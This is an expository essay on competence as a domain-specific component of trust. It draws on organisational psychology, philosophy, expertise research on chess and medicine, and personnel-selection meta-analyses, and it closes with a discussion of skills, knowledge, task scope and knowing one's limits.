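# Competence as domain-specific ability: skills, knowledge, resources and planning in judgements of trust

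## What does it mean to call a trustee competent?

In the study of trust, competence is a party's potential to perform a given task well. People judge it whenever they entrust something that matters to them to someone else, as a patient does with a surgeon or a firm with a supplier. The party that relies on another is the trustor, and the party it relies on is the trustee. Either may be a person, an organisation or a machine. Organisational psychologists study how employees come to trust managers and colleagues, and philosophers study what trust is and when it is warranted. Computer scientists who build multi-agent systems, in which programs act and delegate work to one another, need a rule that a program can use to decide whether to rely on another. Writers in all these fields usually tie competence to an area of activity, since a good accountant may be a poor electrician.

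### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude of the trustor, from trustworthiness, a property of the trustee. A trustworthy person must at least be competent and willing to do what the trustor relies on them to do. Philosophers generally accept competence as a condition and argue much more about willingness, including whether it must come from goodwill or can come from self-interest.

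A person can be justified in trusting someone who is not trustworthy. If a householder hires a builder because of excellent references that turn out to be forged, the trust was justified by good evidence, but the builder was not trustworthy. Another householder picks a name at random and happens to get a trustworthy builder. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a philosophical paper that analyses the two concepts as a pair, compares trust with fear, saying that trust is a fitting response to trustworthy people just as fear is a fitting response to dangerous things. On that view, the second householder's trust succeeds in a limited sense because the builder is trustworthy, but it is still unjustified.

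Much later organisational research takes its definition of trust from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. A supervisor may be willing to let an employee handle an important account but never do so because the stakes look too high; in this model, the trustor acts only when trust exceeds the perceived risk. Trust is also different from finding someone predictable. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment and so keep bad news to themselves.

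### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier writers had proposed anything from one to ten characteristics that lead people to trust someone. Mayer and colleagues reduced these to three. Ability is their name for competence. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee adheres to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. (They note in passing that Aristotle had arrived at much the same list for public speakers, whose listeners look for intelligence, character and goodwill.)

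Mayer and colleagues claim that each of these factors can vary independently of the others, though this does not make them unrelated. Their example is a junior employee looking for a mentor. A candidate who knows the profession and the company's politics is able to help, but might not do so. Another may have outstanding ability and a reputation for integrity but feel no attachment to the employee, who would then think twice before admitting a mistake. A kind mentor who does not know who in the organisation should hear what could seriously harm the employee's career. A perceived lack of any one factor can therefore undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues treat all three as matters of degree, and do not say how low one can fall before trust breaks down.

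Separating competence from benevolence and integrity matters when a trustor judges competence from results. When an employee handles a critical task badly, the manager may attribute the failure to any of the three, and the result alone does not settle which is responsible. To measure competence, a trustor has to rule out reluctance and dishonesty.

Mayer and colleagues define ability as "that group of skills, competencies, and characteristics" by which a party can "have influence within some specific domain". They give the example of an expert who is highly competent in a technical area. Colleagues trust this person with analytic work in that area, but would not choose them to make the first contact with an important customer, because the expert has little aptitude, training or experience in dealing with people. Ability is domain-specific in the sense that the same person can be judged able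 in one domain and not in another. The example illustrates the definition but is not evidence for it, since the paper sets out a theory with propositions for others to test.

They prefer "ability" to "competence" because they wanted a word for something that depends on the task and the situation, whereas words such as "expertise" and "competence" suggest a set of skills that applies to a single, fixed domain. That distinction is debatable, and their own definition mentions a domain too. Their example is again the mentor, whom the employee believes able to advance a career. If top management changes its philosophy, the mentor's skills stay the same, but the employee rates the mentor's ability lower because those skills now have to work in a different setting. On this view, ability depends partly on the person and partly on the person's circumstances. "Competence" can be used in the same sense,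 as in *A Computational Model of Trustworthiness* (Leeftink, Abbink Spaink and colleagues, 2025), which defines it as the trustee's potential to perform a given task efficiently.

### "A trusts B to do X"

Mayer and colleagues remark that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" Philosophers likewise usually treat trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do X. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plants while you are on holiday, but not to look after your daughter. Some authors fill the third place with a valued thing that A leaves in B's care, and others with a domain, so that A trusts B in domain D.

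The formula ties competence to a task. If trusting B to do X includes relying on B to be competent, then the competence in question is competence at X. Your trust in the neighbour to look after the plants can be well placed even if the neighbour is not good with children, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly requires optimism about a person's competence in at least one area rather than every area. This logical point shows only that a claim of competence is incomplete until someone specifies what the competence is for. A trustee could still be competent at every X one could name, and only evidence about actual trustees can show how far competence at one task goes along with competence at others.

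A minority of philosophers deny that the three-place form is basic. People also say that they simply trust someone, with no task in mind (A trusts B), and Paul Faulkner has argued that this two-place trust must come first, because an infant trusts its mother without any thought of what it trusts her to do. Others compare trust with love and friendship, which hardly anyone would analyse as being for a particular purpose. Katherine Hawley has tried to recover the two-place form from the three-place one by treating it as reliance on a person to meet whatever commitments they may have. The dispute has little bearing on competence, because anyone who assesses competence needs a task to assess it against. Even if the infant's trust is the original kind, the infant is not assessing its mother's competence.

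Philosophers also disagree about whether one can trust a machine at all. Many distinguish trust from reliance because people can betray you and objects such as shelves cannot. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that one can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". This disagreement is about motives and commitments. Even if relying on a thing to do a job doesn't count as trusting it, one still has to ask whether it can do the job.

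### Tasks and domains

A task is a particular piece of work, such as rewiring this kitchen or translating this contract. A domain is a family of tasks within which success at one is good evidence of success at another. Mayer and colleagues use the word without defining it, and their examples (a technical area, interpersonal communication) are broad. Defining a domain by evidence has the advantage that we can investigate where its boundaries lie, which may not match job titles or school subjects. If people who translate contracts well also translate poems well, the two tasks belong to one domain, at least for human translators. If they don't, the shared label "translation" will mislead a trustor who relies on it.

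Domains matter because trustors seldom have evidence about the exact task at hand. A householder hiring an electrician to rewire a kitchen may have only a certificate or reports of other kitchens the electrician has rewired. Inferring from these that the electrician can do the present job assumes that the tasks belong to the same domain. Mayer and colleagues propose that assessments of ability may not carry over between dissimilar tasks or situations, but they do not say how dissimilar the tasks have to be.

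### Actual and perceived competence

A trustee's actual competence is also distinct from the competence that the trustor perceives. The three factors in the model of Mayer and colleagues are factors of *perceived* trustworthiness, which is reasonable in a theory of why people trust, because trustors can act only on what they believe. Success at the task, however, depends on the trustee's actual competence. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, who work on teams of humans and artificial agents, therefore represent trust as a belief about trustworthiness and call for that belief to correspond to the teammate's actual trustworthiness.

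*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) draws on psychological models of how people judge one another's characteristics to explain how a trustor arrives at an accurate belief about a trustee. Trustors rely on cues, and their accuracy depends both on the trustee's side, where cues must be relevant and available, and on their own, where they must detect and use them. An electrician's record of passed inspections is a relevant cue, but it doesn't help if nobody publishes it, or if the householder never looks it up, or looks it up but judges by the appearance of the van instead. A confident manner is available to everybody and easy to detect, but its relevance to wiring is doubtful.

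### How much perceived ability counts

The best summary of how far perceived ability leads people to trust is *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007), a meta-analysis that statistically pools earlier studies. It covers 132 independent samples of adults in working or other task-focused settings. Colquitt and colleagues sorted the variables in each study under ability, benevolence or integrity, counting measures of competence, expertise and knowledge as ability. They also included the trustor's propensity to trust, a general readiness to trust other people. They then calculated how strongly each of the four was related to trust, first alone and then with the other three held constant.

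| What the study measured | Correlation with trust | Weight with the other three held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | .67 | .39 |
| Perceived benevolence | .63 | .26 |
| Perceived integrity | .62 | .15 |
| Trustor's propensity to trust | .27 | .12 |

Judged by their correlations with trust, which are corrected for unreliable measurement, the three factors look about equally important, but their weights differ. Ability's weight of .39 means that if two trustees differ by one standard deviation in perceived ability and match in everything else in the table, the model predicts a difference of .39 standard deviations in how much people trust them. Ability had the strongest independent relationship with trust, though benevolence and integrity also had independent relationships with it. Colquitt and colleagues' explanation is that ability covers what a trustee *can* do, while the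 other two cover what the trustee *will* do.

The correlation of .67 for ability is based on 18 samples and 3,885 people, and it was similar for trust in leaders (.68) and in co-workers (.62). It varied considerably between samples, and sampling error and similar artefacts explained less than a tenth of that variation, which suggests that ability matters more in some settings than in others. The authors found a stronger relationship in manufacturing than in management, but they drew no firm conclusion because they had only two samples for manufacturing and three for management.

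The exact weights deserve some caution. In many of the studies, the same people rated both the trustee's ability and their own trust, often at one sitting. This can inflate the relationship and cannot show which of the two influences the other. The three factors also correlate with one another at between .62 and .68, and weights calculated from such closely related measures can be unstable. Mayer and colleagues may be right that ability, benevolence and integrity are separable in principle, but people who fill in questionnaires do not separate them very cleanly. Because the analysis adds the factors up, it also cannot show whether great ability makes up for doubtful goodwill. Sondern and Hertel, in *Revisiting the classic ABI model of trustworthiness*, still describe the interplay of the three as largely unclear, especially where the two parties' interests partly conflict.

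A widely used questionnaire, which guided Colquitt and colleagues in their sorting, asks whether the trustee is capable of performing their job and is well qualified, so it measures perceived competence at a whole job. Their meta-analysis does cover job performance, but mainly that of the person who trusts, and it did not test whether trustees rated as able were in fact able. It is good evidence that beliefs about competence go with trust, but no evidence that those beliefs are correct or fit the particular task.

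### What competence consists of

A trustor who wants to check such a belief needs something more definite than "skills, competencies, and characteristics". Leeftink and colleagues divide competence into skills, knowledge and resources, and count planning as part of knowledge. For a driver who delivers furniture, reversing a van into a narrow yard is a skill. Knowledge includes knowing that the job involves carrying a wardrobe upstairs, and planning an order of stops that reaches every customer before evening. The van is a resource, and if it doesn't start, even a good driver can't deliver the wardrobe.

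## Why is human competence usually specific to a domain?

People gain most of their competence through practice and study, and what they learn applies mainly to material similar to what they practised on or studied. An electrician who has opened hundreds of fuse boxes recognises the common faults on sight and has a routine for dealing with each, but this doesn't help with a tax return. If competence consists largely of recognising such patterns and knowing such routines, a person can be highly competent in one domain and have almost no competence in another.

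### What practice leaves behind

Psychologists worked out much of this account by studying chess, where ratings measure a player's strength precisely. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot looked for differences in how masters and weaker players think. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but they considered better moves. After seeing a board for five seconds, a master could also rebuild the position from memory almost perfectly.

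Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. On real middle-game positions of about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the same kinds of pieces stood on random squares, all three players placed fewer correctly than the beginner had on the real positions, and the stronger players did no better than the weaker ones.

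Someone with a better general memory would have done better on both kinds of board. Chase and Simon concluded that the master's short-term memory, like anyone else's, held about five items, but that each item was a "chunk", a familiar group of four or five pieces. These chunks were not memories of particular games. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions from published games, but he recalled those four only slightly better than the other five (83% of the pieces against 79%). Chase and Simon thought that the same store of patterns explains why good moves occur to masters so quickly.

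Chase and Simon tested only three players, and their result for random boards later needed correcting. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest in 12 of them, all except Chase and Simon's. But the advantage is small. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which chess federations use, recall about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real one. Most of the experiments had too few players to detect so small a difference reliably.

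Gobet and Simon attribute chess masters' better recall of random positions to the number of chunks, or familiar groups of pieces, they know, rather than to better memory in general. A random arrangement will contain a few familiar groups by accident, and a player who knows more groups will notice more of them. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulation, recall of random positions improved as the program learned more chunks from real games.

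The same small advantage appears in other fields. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled 28 samples (903 people) from fields such as bridge, programming, music and sport. Expertise correlated at .41 with recall of scrambled material, or at .29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. The correlation was highest in music (.69), probably because a few shuffled notes on a stave still look much like music. An expert's advantage therefore seems to fade gradually as the material gets less familiar. However, all these experiments tested memory, and competence at the task itself may not fade in the same way.

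### Does training in one task help with another?

Studies of transfer test that inference more directly by training people on one task and measuring how much they improve on another. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*, and tested them before and after on related marking tasks. In another experiment, people practised judging the areas of paper shapes and learned the true area after each guess. They became much better at judging rectangles like those they had practised on, but improved less on other shapes in every case but one.

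Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one task improves performance on another only where the two have elements in common. Somebody who has learned what 49 square centimetres looks like as a rectangle can compare a triangle with it, and somebody who notices that they guess too low can correct for it with any shape. They found no sign that practice had strengthened a general power of observation. Their theory predicts that transfer will be common between similar tasks, which psychologists now call near transfer, and rare between dissimilar ones, which they call far transfer.

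The largest body of later evidence comes from attempts to train the mind in general. Promoters of memory exercises, music and chess lessons, and video games have claimed that these improve reasoning or schoolwork. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues combined ten meta-analyses of such programmes, covering 21,968 participants. They measured each effect as how much more the trained group improved than a control group, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.30 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

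They also corrected for journals' preference for positive results, and for weak control groups by keeping only studies in which the control group also did something demanding and so had similar reason to expect an improvement.

| Studies and corrections | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All studies, uncorrected | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
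| Active control groups only, uncorrected | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The figures for near transfer come only from studies that trained working memory, the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds, and then tested people on other memory tasks. Even this effect is modest, and it was larger in children than in adults. Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a separate meta-analysis of 41 studies, found that the benefit was proportional to the similarity between the trained task and the test, much as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected.

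Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition". *Cognitive Training*, a later review by Gobet and Sala, repeats that the overall effect is null. The effect of musical training is still disputed. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of another of their datasets, reports a significant effect and argues that they had left out near-transfer results for the musicians but not for the active control groups. This criticism concerns only one kind of training, and whether it is right depends partly on which results count as "near".

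The data do not fully support the word "invariant". Most of these programmes lasted weeks or months, whereas a profession takes years to learn. Sala and colleagues do consider schooling, which lasts for years, and describe its effect on general ability as modest but fairly consistent. The studies also do not test whether an accountant's training helps in law, which shares some reading, arithmetic and regulations with accounting. They do show that a trustor has little reason to expect competence in one task to carry over to another merely because both are mentally demanding.

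### Medicine and case specificity

Medicine is a harder test of whether competence is specific to a domain, because all its tasks belong to one profession. Before a hospital lets a new doctor treat patients unsupervised (medical educators call this decision entrustment), someone has to judge the doctor's competence from a limited number of cases. If diagnosis were a single skill, a few cases would be enough to show who has it.

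For *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched experienced physicians work through simulated patients and asked them to think aloud. They expected to find something like a single skill, but the physicians whom colleagues regarded as outstanding did not reason in a visibly different way from the others. Nearly all the physicians formed a few hypotheses within minutes and then looked for evidence to test them. A physician's success on one case only weakly predicted success on the next, with correlations of about .1 to .3. Elstein and colleagues named this *case specificity* and inferred that diagnosis depends mostly on what a doctor knows about the particular problem.

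De Groot found that strong and weak chess players went about choosing a move in much the same way but differed in what they recognised. Similarly, a doctor who has seen many patients with heart failure may recognise an unusual form of it within a minute and still be slow to think of a thyroid disorder.

Correlations between cases can be low even when doctors rarely fail. They describe differences between the people compared, all of whom in these studies had medical training. If every candidate handled 19 cases out of 20 safely, and each failed a different one, the correlations would be close to zero although all of them were highly competent. Case specificity means that an assessor cannot use a few cases to rank doctors or find their particular gaps, but it does not suggest that people without medical training would do as well.

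Later studies of medical students examined where the variation in their scores comes from. In *Multiple tutorial-based assessments*, 384 first-year students each received scores for three clinical domains in each of eight teaching units. Stable differences between students accounted for 10% of the variation. Another 36% came from students doing unusually well or badly in particular units, and only 2% from students doing unusually well or badly in particular clinical domains. The second-year results were similar, at 8%, 28% and 3%. About half of the variation in each year could not be separated from error. Students may also have had different tutors in different units, in which case some of the 36% would reflect differences between tutors.

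### Between cases or within them?

Elstein and colleagues' explanation implies that a student who knows a condition well should do well on most questions about a case of it. In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) checked this with three examinations that 6,342 graduating medical students took in Canada. The examinations consisted of short written cases, each with one or more questions about its critical decisions. The researchers could therefore distinguish between a student doing unexpectedly well or badly on a whole case and doing so on single questions within a case.

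Students' performance varied mostly between questions within the same case. A student might, for instance, make the right diagnosis but choose the wrong drug. On average, the variance from students' interaction with single questions was 0.1106, more than five times the 0.0195 from their interaction with whole cases. Differences between questions in the same case accounted for about 80% of the error variance. Stable differences between students were the smallest component of the variance.

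This unevenness has two possible explanations. Clinical knowledge may come in pieces even smaller than a case, so that "managing heart failure" is already a bundle of separate competences. Or much of the unevenness may be noise, since each student answered each question only once, and a careless slip or an ambiguous wording looks the same in the data as a real gap in knowledge. Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, emphasize the second possibility. They contrast clinical skills with the length of a thumb, which one can define exactly and measure with little error, and point out that psychologists have built theories of clinical reasoning on what may be measurement error.

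Deciding between the two readings would require testing the same students on the same point of knowledge more than once, since real gaps would show up again and slips mostly would not. Norman and colleagues' analysis cannot do this, but it is evidence against the idea that the case is the natural unit of medical competence. According to *Assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation in modern test theory*, case specificity has since become part of a wider controversy over whether the usual statistical models of testing suit medical competence at all.

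### How many cases must an assessor see?

Whatever causes the unevenness, an assessor can reduce its effect by averaging over more cases. A standard formula in test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the size of the improvement. If any two cases correlate at *r*, then the average score over *k* cases has a reliability of

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between candidates. It is also the expected correlation between this examination and another of the same length with new cases. Examiners often want at least .80 when a licence depends on the result. The table applies the formula to the range of correlations that Elstein and colleagues found.

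| Correlation between cases | Reliability with 1 case | With 5 cases | With 10 cases | Cases needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .10 | .36 | .53 | 36 |
| .20 | .20 | .56 | .71 | 16 |
| .30 | .30 | .68 | .81 | 10 |

An assessor who watches a trainee handle five patients has a poor basis for comparing that trainee with others, even if they judge each performance perfectly. The usual remedy is to use many short cases instead of a few long ones.

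Norman and colleagues' result changes this advice a little. If most of the unevenness lies between questions, the number of questions matters more than the number of cases. With their variances, a 40-question examination has only about 15% more error variance with 20 cases than with 40, and about 45% more with ten. Each new case also takes time to read. They calculated that, for a fixed examination time, two or three questions per case work best and one per case works worst.

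The choice of design made little difference, since reliability only ranged from .541 to .579. By the same formula, even the most reliable design would need an examination nearly three times as long to reach .80. Anyone who trusts a person because of one or two impressive performances is relying on much less evidence than that.

### The case for general ability

Human competence is partly general, since people's scores on different mental tests are related. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and researchers have since found the same pattern in many kinds of tests. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at puzzles with shapes, although there are many exceptions. Psychologists call what these tests have in common general mental ability.

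General ability also predicts how well people do their jobs. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on hiring and put the correlation between general ability tests and job performance at .51 for jobs of medium complexity. The correlation was higher for professional and managerial jobs and lower but still positive for unskilled ones. For decades, many hiring specialists therefore regarded a general ability test as the best single way to choose among applicants without experience of the job.

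Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argue that this figure is much too high because of a statistical correction. An employer who hires only high scorers can't observe how well the rejected applicants would have worked. Because the people hired differ little in their scores, the correlation between scores and job performance among them understates the correlation among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. In many of the studies, however, the people tested already had the job. They took the test for research and had not been hired by their scores on it. Sackett and colleagues hold that such studies need little or no adjustment, but that earlier meta-analyses made a large one.

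| Way of predicting job performance | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test of general mental ability | .51 | .31 |
| Test of job knowledge | .48 | .40 |
| Sample of the work itself | .54 | .33 |
| Structured interview (the same job-related questions for everyone) | .51 | .42 |

If scores and performance follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of .51 means that about 67% of the applicants in the top half on the test would also be in the top half on the job. With a correlation of .31, the figure is 60%, and chance alone would give 50%. For tests of job knowledge, it is 63% on the new estimates.

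A test of general ability predicts job performance slightly better than a test of job knowledge on the older figures, but worse on the newer ones. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, an article from the American professional society for this field, suggests that structured interviews may now be the strongest predictor. The ranking of these predictors is less certain than the drop in the estimate for general ability, because the estimates come from different sets of studies and jobs. A test of job knowledge makes sense only for applicants who have had a chance to learn the job.

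Some other hiring specialists reject the revision, objecting that leaving out the correction artificially lowers the estimate and that the new analysis should have allowed for the complexity of jobs. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, by Berry, Lievens and colleagues, again describes the older estimates as considerable overestimates, but Sackett co-wrote it, so it is not independent support. Anyone who holds that all competence is local still has to explain why, even on the lower estimate, a test that contains nothing about a job predicts performance in it to some extent.

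### How both findings can hold

Transfer studies test whether learning one thing makes a person better at another, while correlations between tests show whether people who are good at one thing tend to be good at another. Abilities can be correlated without any transfer between them if some people learn most things faster than others do. A quick learner who studies both chess and accountancy will probably become better than average at both, even though learning chess doesn't improve their accountancy.

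Sala and colleagues give this explanation for why some people excel in several fields. Schmidt and Hunter likewise thought that general ability improves job performance mainly because more able people learn more about the job, and learn it sooner. Research on chess gives this view some support. In *Checking the academic selection argument*, a meta-analysis, Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues (2017) found that chess players do better than non-players on cognitive skills related to intelligence. Yet only three studies compared chess lessons with another demanding activity, and they found almost no effect of the lessons on such skills. The most likely explanation is that people with higher ability are more inclined to take up chess and keep at it.

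For a trustor, general ability is therefore better evidence of what a person could learn than of what they can do now. A firm that plans to train a recruit for two years has good reason to consider general ability, but a householder who needs a kitchen rewired this week does not.

How specific competence appears to be also depends on whom researchers study. Job applicants vary widely in general ability, but medical students vary less because they have all passed a difficult selection process. When people have similar general ability, differences in specific knowledge account for more of the variation in their performance. Stable differences between students account for only 8% to 10% of the variation in tutorial scores, perhaps partly because applicants who would have scored lowest never got into medical school.

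### How finely should one draw a domain?

If success at one task in a domain must be good evidence of success at the others, it is unclear whether medicine is a domain. Suppose that doctors' performance on any two cases correlates at .10. Success with one patient is then very weak evidence of success with another, so every case would be its own domain. But average performance over 36 cases would correlate at .80 with average performance over 36 new ones, and by that measure all of medicine looks like a single domain. The doctors and their knowledge are the same in both calculations, and only the amount of evidence and the breadth of the prediction differ.

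The data also give no smallest unit at which to stop dividing competence into domains. Norman and colleagues found more unevenness within cases than between them. Thorndike and Woodworth even asked whether judging an area of 41 square centimetres is a different ability from judging one of 42. One of their subjects made errors of 6.2 square centimetres at the first size and only 3.1 at the second. They thought such jumps were too frequent to be chance, although this one was based on ten guesses at each size. A domain that narrow would be of no use, because a trustor would almost never have evidence from inside it.

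Defining domains broadly gives a trustor plenty of evidence but lets them rely on successes that have little to do with the task. Sala and colleagues cite studies in which experts performed significantly worse when they moved from their field to one of its sub-domains. How broadly to define a domain therefore depends on how quickly performance falls as tasks become less similar, how much evidence the trustor can get, and how serious a mistake would be.

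How narrowly to draw the domain also depends on whether the trustor cares about an average or a single outcome. A hospital that employs a doctor for years entrusts her with thousands of cases, so her average over a broad sample of cases gives it most of the information it needs. A patient brings only one case. If doctors' performance on one case correlates at .10 with their performance on another, even a perfectly known long-run average would correlate at only about .32 with performance on that patient's case. A patient with a rare disease therefore has good reason to draw the domain more narrowly than the hospital does and ask how many people with the disease the doctor has treated.

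## How do skills, knowledge, planning and resources differ?

Treatment for a rare disease can fail even when the doctor has long experience of it. She may understand the disease well but be clumsy at the procedure that treats it. Or she may be good at both but work in a hospital that doesn't stock the drug she needs. Leeftink and colleagues distinguish these cases by assessing skills, knowledge and resources separately, each for the domain of the task.

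They describe resources as assets that the trustee has or can access, such as a working vehicle or being of legal age. A trustee either has the asset or lacks it, whereas skills and knowledge come from education and experience and can improve gradually. A furniture delivery driver may get better at reversing over the years, but on a given morning he either has a van or he doesn't. For Leeftink and colleagues, knowledge includes facts about the domain, an understanding of the task's scope and limits, and the ability to come up with an adequate plan.

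They add that competence also depends on factors such as a person's physical characteristics, values and attitudes. Values fit badly in this list because Leeftink and colleagues use them to model benevolence and integrity. A trustor who also counts values towards competence can no longer tell whether a trustee is unable or unwilling to do the task.

### Where the division comes from

The earlier work that Leeftink and colleagues cite for each part of this account supports it only loosely. They cite a survey by Poon (2013), *Effects of benevolence, integrity, and ability on trust‐in‐supervisor*, for the claim that competence is specific to a domain and for the three components. Poon questioned 107 white-collar workers from various organisations in Malaysia. Perceived ability, benevolence and integrity all predicted how much the workers trusted their supervisors. High ability could make up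 for lower integrity, and vice versa, but only when workers thought the supervisor was benevolent.

That result is evidence about how ability combines with the other two factors, which the meta-analysis by Colquitt and colleagues could not show. But it comes from one small survey in which people reported their own views at a single time. Poon also treats ability as one quantity, so the results cannot show whether it consists of skills, knowledge and resources.

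*Measuring Competence?* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1994), the other source for the three components, comes closer. Henderson and Cockburn used internal data on the research programmes of ten large pharmaceutical companies to explain why some discover drugs more productively than others. They distinguished "component" competence, which consists of local knowledge and particular resources, from "architectural" competence, the ability to bring these together. They measured output by counting important patents, and found strong evidence that companies did better where they had a record in the disease concerned and where information flowed freely across the company's boundaries and between its scientific disciplines.

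Henderson and Cockburn treat knowledge and resources as parts of competence, but they group them in one component and study organisations, which own laboratories and employ specialists. Their architectural competence resembles planning but has no obvious counterpart among skills, knowledge and resources.

Leeftink and colleagues cite a philosophical work, Ruokonen's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Responsibility* (2013), for the claim that knowledge includes scope and planning. A philosophical argument can give reasons why a trustworthy person should understand a task and plan for it, but it cannot show that these abilities go together in actual people. The division is therefore best treated as a proposal, whose value depends on whether a trustor can tell the components apart and whether doing so leads to better decisions.

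### Skill and knowledge

The best-known argument for separating skill from knowledge of facts comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who set it out in a lecture in 1945 and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle opposed the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule or fact and then applying it. People can consider a rule well or badly, since they may pick one that doesn't suit the case. If doing anything well required first considering a rule well, considering that rule well would require considering another, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that knowing *how* to do something is different from knowing *that* something is true.

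He also observed that the two grow in different ways. A driver learns at a particular moment that a bridge is closed and cannot half know it, but he can partly know how to handle a van and improve later. Knowledge of a domain can increase gradually, as Leeftink and colleagues say, but mainly because a person learns more facts. A skill can improve even if the person learns nothing they could put into words. A trustor who scores a driver's knowledge at 0.5 should therefore ask which facts are missing, because not knowing the height of the van matters more than not knowing the history of the firm.

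Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in *Knowing How* (2001), arguing that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They say the regress never starts, because people constantly use what they know without first considering it, as when they turn a doorknob to leave a room. Somebody knows how to ride a bicycle if they know in a practical manner, of some way of riding, that it is a way for them to ride. A person who has only watched others ride does not know this in a practical manner. Critics have objected that this "practical manner" reintroduces Ryle's distinction under another name.

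Stanley and Williamson also distinguish knowing how to do something from being able to do it. They argue that a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play but no longer can. The skill that matters to a trustor is a capacity to act reliably, so even if knowing how is knowledge of a fact, someone can have that knowledge without having the skill.

The dispute is about what kind of mental state knowing how is, and a trustor doesn't need to settle it. Both sides accept that a person can know many truths about an activity and still do it badly. A removal firm can ask a driver whether he knows the van's weight limit, but it has to watch him reverse to find out how well he does it. When he makes a mistake, the firm can also consider what would correct it. He lacked knowledge if one sentence from the dispatcher would be enough ("the bridge on Mill Lane is too low for you"), and skill if he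 needs weeks of practice.

Some abilities mix skill and knowledge. The familiar groups of pieces that chess masters recognise are in one sense knowledge about chess, but masters learn them through practice and could not list most of them. A trustor would test this ability better by giving the person positions to play than by asking questions.

### Knowing what the task includes

A delivery driver who reverses perfectly and knows every street can still fail if he leaves the wardrobe on the pavement because he thinks the job ends there. Karen Jones explains in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* why such mistakes are common. A trustworthy person has to recognise that somebody is counting on them, and roughly for what, but people seldom count on others for one clearly specified action. More often they have in mind a loosely described project, or something they hope the other person will look after.

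Jones points out that a trustee who is too ready to think that others are counting on them becomes meddlesome, while one who is too slow to think so fails to do things that others are counting on them to do. Judging this correctly usually takes social understanding, so it can be hard to be trustworthy towards someone from a very different culture.

Knowledge of a task's scope differs from other domain knowledge because it depends partly on what this trustor wants. A driver can't know from twenty years of deliveries whether today's customer expects him to assemble the bed. The customer can often tell him, and has less reason to blame his competence if the instructions were vague. A driver who knows the scope may still need authorisation for a particular step. For example, he may see that the wardrobe will go in only if he takes a door off its hinges, but need the customer's permission to do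 that.

### Knowing one's limits

The "limits" of a task that Leeftink and colleagues mention could mean where the task ends. But a trustee also needs to know the limits of their own methods and abilities, because a person can understand exactly what a task requires without knowing that they can't do it.

The 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, which killed dozens of workers, is an example from engineering. According to Nickel's *Trust in engineering*, most accounts hold the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, largely responsible. Without sufficient testing, he extended cantilever construction, in which the arms of a bridge reach out from their supports, beyond the range in which engineers had used it before. During construction, engineers and workers on the site saw increasing signs of strain and failing material, but Cooper was out of touch with them.

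The task had a clear scope, which was to design a bridge across the St Lawrence. On Nickel's account, Cooper relied on a method whose earlier success was weak evidence that it would work in the new case. In other words, he drew the domain too broadly. He was also out of touch with the site, so he lacked information that might have corrected the mistake. However, Nickel only briefly summarises a disaster with many causes, and the summary does not show how aware Cooper was of the risk. The bridge falls either way, but an engineer who doesn't know he has passed the limits of his method lacks knowledge, while one who knows and carries on without telling anybody lacks integrity.

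Jones makes knowledge of one's limits part of what she calls *rich* trustworthiness. A person has *basic* trustworthiness towards someone in a domain if they are competent in it and would treat the other's counting on them as a compelling reason to act. Rich trustworthiness also requires them to signal reliably what others can count on them for. They must neither signal abilities they lack nor hide those they have, so they must be competent at assessing their own competence. Jones thinks friends can help by showing us our strengths and weaknesses, and that certification boards, when they work properly, can correct professionals' views of what they are able to do.

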